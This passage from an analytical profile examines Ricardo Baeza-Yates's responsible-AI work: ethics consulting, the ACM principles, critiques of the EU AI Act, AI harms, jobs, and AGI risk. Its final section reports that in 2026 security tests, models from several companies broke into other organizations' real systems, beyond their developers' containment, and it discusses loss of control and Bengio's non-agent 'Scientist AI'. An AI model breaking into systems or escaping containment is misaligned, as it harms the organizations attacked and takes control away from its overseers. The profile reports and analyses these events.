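The institute was selling companies help with applying principles while Baeza-Yates was helping to write them. Its method came from Cansu Canca, who founded the AI Ethics Lab and became director of the institute's Responsible AI Practice. In 2018 her lab developed the Puzzle-solving in Ethics (PiE) model, which treats ethical questions as puzzles for ethicists and engineers to solve together while they design a product. AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* contrasts this "ethics integration" with "ethics policing", in which a reviewer approves or rejects the work.

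PiE has four parts. A roadmap assesses what an organization needs, and a strategy sets up procedures for recurring problems. An analysis looks for the ethical questions in a particular product, and training teaches staff to recognize them. Northeastern University's brochure *Responsible AI Practice* (2025) lists much the same four services under other names, plus independent advice.

Baeza-Yates told Zicari (2022), in *On Responsible AI*, that the institute also provided algorithmic audits, an on-demand ethics board and a registry of AI systems. He didn't describe the registry, but such registries generally list the systems an organization runs so that all of them get reviewed. VentureBeat's *Verizon exec reveals responsible AI strategy amid Wild West landscape* reports that Verizon, one of the institute's clients, requires its data scientists to register models with a central team for this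 purpose. The article doesn't credit the institute with that rule.

The AI Ethics Advisory Board followed in July 2022, with 44 members and Canca and Baeza-Yates as co-chairs. A small group of members with relevant expertise handles each question a company brings. Canca called it "not a review board or a compliance board" in Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*. Baeza-Yates told TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* that clients could ignore the board's advice, although it might publicize its recommendations if a technology was risky. The analyst Kashyap Kompella told TechTarget that such a board has to be able to change how a company designs and deploys a product that breaches the principles. By that standard, the board's only real power was the threat of publicity, which a company could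 avoid by not consulting it.

Baeza-Yates also compiled ten questions for companies to ask before using AI. In the 2024 talk, he presented them as based on the ACM principles, but he had already mentioned them to Zicari eight months before the statement came out. In condensed form, they are:

1. Does the system benefit society?
2. Does it rest on proven science, or at least a reasonable hypothesis?
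3. Do you have the authority to build it?
4. Do you have the right experts, including experts in the field where it will be used?
5. Is the solution proportionate to the problem?
6. Have you checked for bias in the data, the model's objective and the feedback from users?
7. Have you fitted the model to the problem, without arbitrary thresholds or the assumption that all errors are equally bad?
8. Is it secure, safe, private and legal?
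9. Do users know how it affects their lives, and do they need explanations?
10. Can people contest its decisions, and can auditors examine them?

The first four questions concern legitimacy and competency. Baeza-Yates gave the example of French schools that wanted to install cameras. He said a court ruled against them because the people who approved the cameras lacked the authority, valid consent was impossible, and a guard at the door would have been enough. The seventh question is the most useful to an engineer. Someone who scores 0.799 against a cutoff of 0.8 is no different in practice from someone who passes, and Baeza-Yates advises building systems that can answer "I don't know".

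Baeza-Yates told the developers never to audit an illegitimate system, because the audit makes the system look respectable. This is sensible advice for a consultant whose client will advertise the result, but it is less convincing as a rule for everyone, because an outside audit may be the only way to gather evidence against a system that is already harming people.

It is hard to tell how well any of this worked. Baeza-Yates said in 2022 that details of client projects were confidential, and the institute doesn't appear to have published a full audit report or any figures on what its advice changed. The closest it comes is a short summary, in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Resources*, of a bias audit for an unnamed insurer whose model predicted how long-term disability claims would be resolved. The auditors interviewed stakeholders, tested whether the model was fair to both groups and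 individuals, and recommended ways to reduce bias. The summary leaves out how much bias they found and whether the insurer followed the advice.

The institute devised a way for Verizon to monitor fairness as part of its risk assessments. Baeza-Yates told Northeastern University that the method's effect would depend on the people using it and the support they got. The case study is available only to people who fill in a form on the Institute for Experiential AI's page *Verizon Communications*.

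A Northeastern audit from 2020 shows that more openness is possible, though it doesn't appear to be the institute's work. *Algorithm Audits* describes how Professor Wilson and a team examined the source code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. They asked a narrow question, but one that an outsider can understand and check: whether the code correctly applied the American "four-fifths rule". Under that rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 50% of men pass and 35% of women do, the ratio is 0.7 and the model fails.

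### Do principles change practice?

Nobody has to follow the ACM statement, a limitation it largely acknowledges. It calls its principles "inspirational" and expresses doubt that market forces will make companies weigh risks to other people when their own interests differ. It therefore calls for lawmakers to require, or at least encourage, impact assessments and levels of explainability and auditability suited to each class of system. It also calls for policymakers to mandate audit trails, the records an auditor needs to reconstruct a decision.

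The best evidence on the objection is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness has clearly grown. Before 2023, many developers thought fairness and explainability were irrelevant to their work, while more recent studies describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and internal rules. Published principles probably contributed. In Australia, for example, practitioners' awareness reflected the government's AI ethics principles.

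But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 found the available guidance too abstract to use. In one survey of over 1,000 executives, companies struggled with published guidelines because they didn't correspond to stages of development. Baeza-Yates's diagram of stages partly addresses this problem, but an engineer who knows that minimizing harm applies during design still doesn't know which test to run or what result is good enough. Most of the ACM principles have no test comparable to FA\*IR, which gives a list of candidates a pass or a fail.

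Most of the studies in the review relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are much better evidence of what people in the industry notice and complain about than of whether AI systems now harm fewer people.

Deng and colleagues do support the authors' call for regulation. Employees often got money and staff for responsible AI by pointing to legal risk, sometimes before the law in question had taken effect. But in regulated fields such as finance and human resources, companies made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it. The review calls this kind of outcome "symbolic compliance" and recommends that regulators make organizations justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. The ACM's proposal has the same problem, because the supermarket could keep a perfect audit trail showing that it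 rejected older applicants for years and never act on it.

There is no clear sign that any law draws on the 2022 statement. NIST, the American standards agency, lists it among the references in the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use that framework, so some of the ACM's ideas may reach them that way. But the framework is voluntary, whereas Baeza-Yates and Matthews wanted mandatory audit trails.

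## His public arguments on AI law and generative AI

Baeza-Yates rejects both common alternatives to the term "responsible AI". He objects that "ethical AI" treats a machine as a moral agent, although ethics is a human trait. "Trustworthy AI" also attributes a human trait to a machine, and it asks people to trust something that sometimes fails. He told Zicari that we can't trust a system unless it is right every time, so the focus should move from its accuracy to its errors and the people they harm. In *Recomendaciones para una IA responsable*, he adds that the word "trustworthy" puts the burden on users instead of the system's makers. In 2023 he compared the term to a ticket for "trustworthy aviation" a hundred years ago, which should have worried a passenger because something that works doesn't need the adjective.

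The European Commission's expert group on AI did much to popularize the word "trustworthy" with its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group argued that people won't adopt AI, and so won't benefit from it, unless it deserves their trust. It wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it applied "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the software. It used aviation as an example to argue that trust depends on the whole arrangement and not only on the components.

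The group's position is easier to defend. People reasonably trust doctors who make mistakes, and Baeza-Yates himself says in his slides that systems don't need to be perfect. He concedes that responsibility is a human trait, and replies that the law already extends it to institutions. But if "responsible AI" can refer to the institutions behind a system, so can "trustworthy AI". His point about the burden is stronger. The word "trustworthy" encourages users to ask whether they should rely on a system, rather than who will answer for it when it fails, which is the question "responsible" raises.

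Misplaced trust is a real problem, though. In an interview with Graells-Garrido in *De Beauchef a Silicon Valley* (2025), Baeza-Yates cited the linguist Emily Bender's view that a search engine that is wrong 1% of the time is worse than one that is wrong half the time, because people stop checking the better one. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. In 1,000 searches, the better engine gives 10 wrong answers, and a trusting user accepts them all. The worse one gives 500, so a suspicious user would have to catch more than 98% of them to accept fewer. Still, one of the 10 may be a wrong drug dose, and the user will get no warning.

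He prefers the term "responsible AI", which he and Usama Fayyad used in the title of their 2024 article for *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, "Responsible AI: An Urgent Mandate". *Responsible AI Day* (2024), a summary of a conference program, cites the article alongside the ACM statement. He is less attached to the term "AI". In his 2023 talk at the Complexity Science Hub, he said he liked the name "machine usefulness" because it makes clear that the goal is to help people. Helga Nowotny, who chairs the hub's advisory board, suggested the name.

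### Three objections to the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, requires transparency about others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. In February 2022, Baeza-Yates told Zicari that he objected to the proposed law because it regulates a technology and divides risk into classes. By 2023 he had added that it ignores software that doesn't use AI.

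Baeza-Yates argues that laws should regulate problems rather than a particular technology. He wants each sector to have rules that apply whatever technology is used, as food and health rules do. Otherwise, he argues, lawmakers will need new laws for blockchain and quantum computing. He told the Complexity Science Hub that the EU AI Act would be the first law to regulate the use of a technology. That is wrong, since the EU has had separate rules for genetically modified organisms since 1990.

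The Act is also more sectoral than his objection suggests. Its list of high-risk uses covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, so a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose. His objection fits the rules on general-purpose models better. Lawmakers added those rules after the 2021 proposal, and they apply to a model whatever its users do with it. But there is a good reason for them, since one model may serve a hospital, a bank and a school, and it makes little sense for three regulators to examine its training separately.

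He doesn't apply the objection consistently either. In an interview with Martínez and Gutiérrez, *Mi utopía es que si la IA hace todos los trabajos*, he recommended studying China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which regulate a technology, for ideas that Chile could copy.

Baeza-Yates argues that risk should be treated as continuous. He says that the Act's four classes don't exist in reality and that their boundaries are arbitrary. In 2023 he asked why there was a "high" and a "low" but no "medium". He also expects companies that assess themselves to choose the lowest class they can.

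Risk may be continuous, but many legal duties, such as inspections, either apply to a company or don't, so laws that impose them need a cutoff. For example, the adopted Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model just below that threshold is hardly safer than one just above it, though the Commission can also designate models below it.

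His worry about self-assessment has held up better. The Act lets a provider decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and can't use this exception for systems that profile people, but it still makes the first judgment and has the most to gain from it.

His best objection is that the law should also cover systems that use no AI. His July 2026 slides, *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, give the example of Robodebt, an Australian program that compared welfare records with averaged tax data and issued 470,000 wrong debts between 2016 and 2020. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spent the other half unemployed and on benefits. Dividing their income evenly across the year gives $1,000 every fortnight, so this simple calculation, which needs no AI,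 makes them appear to have been earning while claiming benefits.

He gave Martínez and Gutiérrez a British example, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. It showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches.

The Act would probably cover neither. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. But Baeza-Yates goes too far when he says a system without AI is free of regulation. His own June 2023 slides quote Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, whether or not AI makes them. That article has exceptions, including consent, and it doesn't apply when a person genuinely takes part in the decision.

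In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, but it kept the risk classes and the definition of AI. The proposal therefore addressed none of his three objections, and he repeated them in July 2026. He had already advised Chile to regulate all software sector by sector instead of copying the EU law, in the interview with Graells-Garrido.

### Approval in stages

Zicari challenged the idea of technology-neutral law. He said AI often produces results that nobody can explain, so using it for critical decisions about people would be like selling a medicine with lethal side effects. Baeza-Yates replied that the analogy was poor, because studies of a new medicine must find out why its side effects occur before anyone approves it. He thought medicine was a better model for the solution, with a body like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approving systems after a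 three-phase study with real people. Only systems that could harm someone would need approval.

His reply overstates what drug trials show. They measure how often a medicine helps and harms, and regulators have approved useful drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood. This helps his proposal, because a trial can test a system whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

He didn't say what the phases would involve. In the first, an employer might run a hiring program alongside its recruiters and compare their choices, without acting on the program's. In the second, the program could influence decisions on a few hundred real applications, with a person reviewing each rejection. In the third, several employers could randomly assign applications to the program or their usual process and compare the results. Such testing would be far more demanding than the AI Act, which lets most providers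 of high-risk systems check their own compliance.

The FDA is an awkward model for Baeza-Yates, who objects to risk classes, because it sorts medical devices into three of them. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale, and many in the middle class need only be similar enough to a device already on the market. He told Zicari that the agency approves each medicine or device through a three-phase study, but that description fits new drugs much better than devices.

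Trials also miss rare harms. If n people use a system and none comes to serious harm, the highest rate of harm still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A trial of 3,000 people that finds no harm can't rule out harm to one user in 1,000. For a chatbot with a billion users, harm to one in a million would mean 1,000 victims, and ruling that out would take a trial of about three million people. Chatbots also change every few months and have no single purpose to test. Staged approval suits hiring or medical software much better.

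In *¿Podemos contener a la inteligencia artificial generativa?* ("Can We Contain Generative AI?", 2023), Baeza-Yates suggested interim rules for every application, with or without AI. Some are practical, such as impact assessments, thorough testing before release and a ban on using terms of service to escape liability. Others are much harder to accept. One would require results to be true and accurate, which no chatbot could guarantee. Another, which he credits to China's draft rules, would forbid anonymous users. He doesn't discuss how this would harm people who need privacy.

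### How his list of harms grew

In an early, undated talk description, Baeza-Yates lists five problems: discrimination, "phrenology" (judging character from faces or other biometric data), unfair online commerce, stupid models and wasteful computing. Language models appear only as examples of discrimination and wasteful computing. His June 2023 slides add mental health, and his February 2024 seminar also covered disinformation and copyright. His February 2026 slides add cognitive loss, and those from July add "work abuse and replacement".

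**Discrimination.** In an opinion article for VentureBeat (2022), Baeza-Yates wrote that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, produced violent completions for sentences about Muslims four times as often as for sentences about Christians and 16 times as often as for sentences about atheists. In the original study, *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abid, Farooqi and Zou gave the model the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. Adding a positive description of Muslims reduced this to as few as 20. According to the Complexity Science Hub's account of his talk, the model produced a list of violent completions before a single reasonable one. This overstates the result, since 34 of the 100 completions were not violent. The finding is strong evidence about GPT-3 but little evidence about the models of 2026.

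His evidence on gender is more limited. InstructGPT, a smaller successor, completed "every man wonders" with a thought about the meaning of life, and "every woman wonders" with "what it would be like to be a man". He gives only one completion for each prompt, although he says he had other examples.

In the same article, Baeza-Yates argues that models don't understand language. GPT-3 had called Dalí's paintings "jarring", which he thought was a mistake because the word usually describes sounds. But English speakers often call colors and images jarring. Communications of the ACM has since reported hints that language models sometimes do more than match statistical patterns. The philosopher Ben Levinstein thinks they form simplified hypotheses about parts of the world, which help determine what they write. In his July 2026 slides, Baeza-Yates still says that models don't understand anything.

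**Energy use and emissions.** His slides show the figure "57 years" and cite Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). That paper reports a 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues that one training project emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 57 times the 5 tonnes an average person is responsible for each year. The project included an automated search through many model designs, so it wasn't a typical training run. His 2026 slides also put the cost of ChatGPT at ten times that of a web search. If he means energy, the figure looks outdated for a typical text request, though long tasks use far more. Google reported in 2025 that a median text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, slightly less than the 0.3 it had given for a web search in 2009.

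**Disinformation.** In February 2023, ChatGPT included Baeza-Yates in a list of leading Brazilian AI researchers who had died. It said that he wasn't Brazilian, but that he had worked for years at the University of São Paulo and died in 2021. A later version described him as alive, but its biography of him contained seven false statements. This is a good example of error, but not of disinformation, which is deliberate. His examples of fake images, including one of Donald Trump's arrest, are closer to disinformation.

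He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that disinformation in the 2024 elections had more effect than people think, but offered no measurement. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 deepfakes from that year's elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. He also warned of a subtler problem, "cultural colonization". Chatbots are trained mainly on sources from the United States and other rich countries, so a Chilean student gets the answer that there are seven continents, although many Latin Americans learn that the Americas are a single continent.

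Baeza-Yates discusses copyright in less detail than the other harms. His 2023 rules would require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data, but he doesn't explain when training on a protected work should count as a violation.

Baeza-Yates's main example of harm to mental health is a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He relied on press reports. He first wrote that the conversations lasted six months, but in his 2026 slides he gives six weeks, as the press did. He also calls the underlying model "ChatJ", but its name was GPT-J. In the 2026 slides, he counts 18 suicides, six of them by teenagers, and seven murders. This count shows that the problem goes beyond one case, but it can't establish how many of these people would have died anyway.

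Other users report benefits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a survey in which 63% of American college students said AI companions had reduced their loneliness or anxiety. It also warns that these companions are endlessly agreeable by design. Such agreeableness may comfort a lonely student but endanger someone who is suicidal, so an average benefit doesn't show that the product is safe.

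**Cognitive loss.** Baeza-Yates fears that people will lose skills they no longer practice, and asks how many can still find their way around a city without GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) offer some evidence for the comparison. They found that drivers who used GPS more had worse spatial memory, and that heavier use went with a steeper decline over three years, though they retested only 13 people. Findings about navigation may not extend to writing or reasoning, but Baeza-Yates has made the issue a priority. TWAS (2026) announced an August lecture in which he would discuss generative AI's threats to higher education and mental health.

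### Jobs, inequality and access

On 3 September 2026, the Chilean newspaper *El Mercurio* asked Baeza-Yates about an essay by Bill Gates on the turbulent effects of AI. In the interview, which appears in GDA's *La IA ha aumentado la desigualdad económica y también la brecha digital*, he said that AI would create jobs as well as destroy them. He was concerned that most of the jobs now disappearing are the easiest to get, including first jobs after university. He said people need to be apprentices before they can master a job, and pointed to rising youth unemployment in the United States.

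The American data partly support him. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 rose from 8.7% in July 2023 to 10.8% in July 2025. Hiring slowed in general, so this rise alone doesn't implicate AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, provides better evidence by using payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. This fits his point about apprentices but doesn't establish that most of the jobs lost are entry-level.

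He also said that AI is making a few people rich while those who suffer from it are generally the poorest. But when Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, the least experienced gained most from an AI assistant. That helps only beginners who get hired, however, and the finding doesn't show who receives the profits.

His most specific claim is that half the world's people can't use generative AI because they lack internet access, don't speak a widely used language or face some other obstacle. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people, about a quarter of the world, were offline in 2025. For his claim to hold, nearly two billion people who are online would also have to be unable to use generative AI. His 2022 article noted that only 312 of about 7,100 languages had an active Wikipedia, but counting languages exaggerates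 the gap, since most people speak a large language and many speak two languages. Half seems too high for the share of people who can't use these tools at all, though it may be a fair estimate of the share who can't use them well.

Baeza-Yates told Martínez and Gutiérrez that his utopia was for AI to do the jobs people dislike while a universal income let everyone follow their passions. In the *El Mercurio* interview, he said that only coordinated global action could change the current course.

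### Marketing, "dystopian" predictions and loss of control

He told *El Mercurio* that essays like Gates's help balance both big technology companies' exaggerated marketing and some scientists' "dystopian" predictions. His view has changed little since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He wrote then that the letter was based on exaggerated dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though he welcomed the attention it drew. In June 2026 he co-organized Digital Futures' *Workshop on Responsible AI vs. AGI Hype* (2026) in Stockholm to turn attention to what the organizers called real risks.

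The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, another organizer, offered the most developed argument there. She doubts the assumption, behind many predictions of catastrophe, that a sufficiently intelligent system will probably become an agent with its own goals and the power to pursue them. She thinks the real catastrophic risks come from treating AI systems as agents when they aren't.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the 2023 letter, takes loss of control seriously without relying on that link. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. They think a system can be intelligent without being an agent, and they worry because companies are deliberately building agents. In a 2024 essay on arguments against taking AI safety seriously, Bengio answered the complaint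 that such warnings distract from present harms. He wrote that society can work on both, and that uncertainty about when more dangerous systems will arrive is a reason to prepare early.

Baeza-Yates's 2023 description of AI as mostly a way to automate mundane tasks is also out of date. AI agents now complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. During security tests in 2026, models from several leading companies broke into other organizations' real computer systems.

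Those break-ins don't fit his division between real harms and AGI hype, though they don't prove that AI will permanently escape human control. The developers failed to contain their models, whether or not the models had intentions. He wrote in his July 2026 slides that models "have no intentions, but they can cause harm", and by that standard loss of control belongs on his list of harms.
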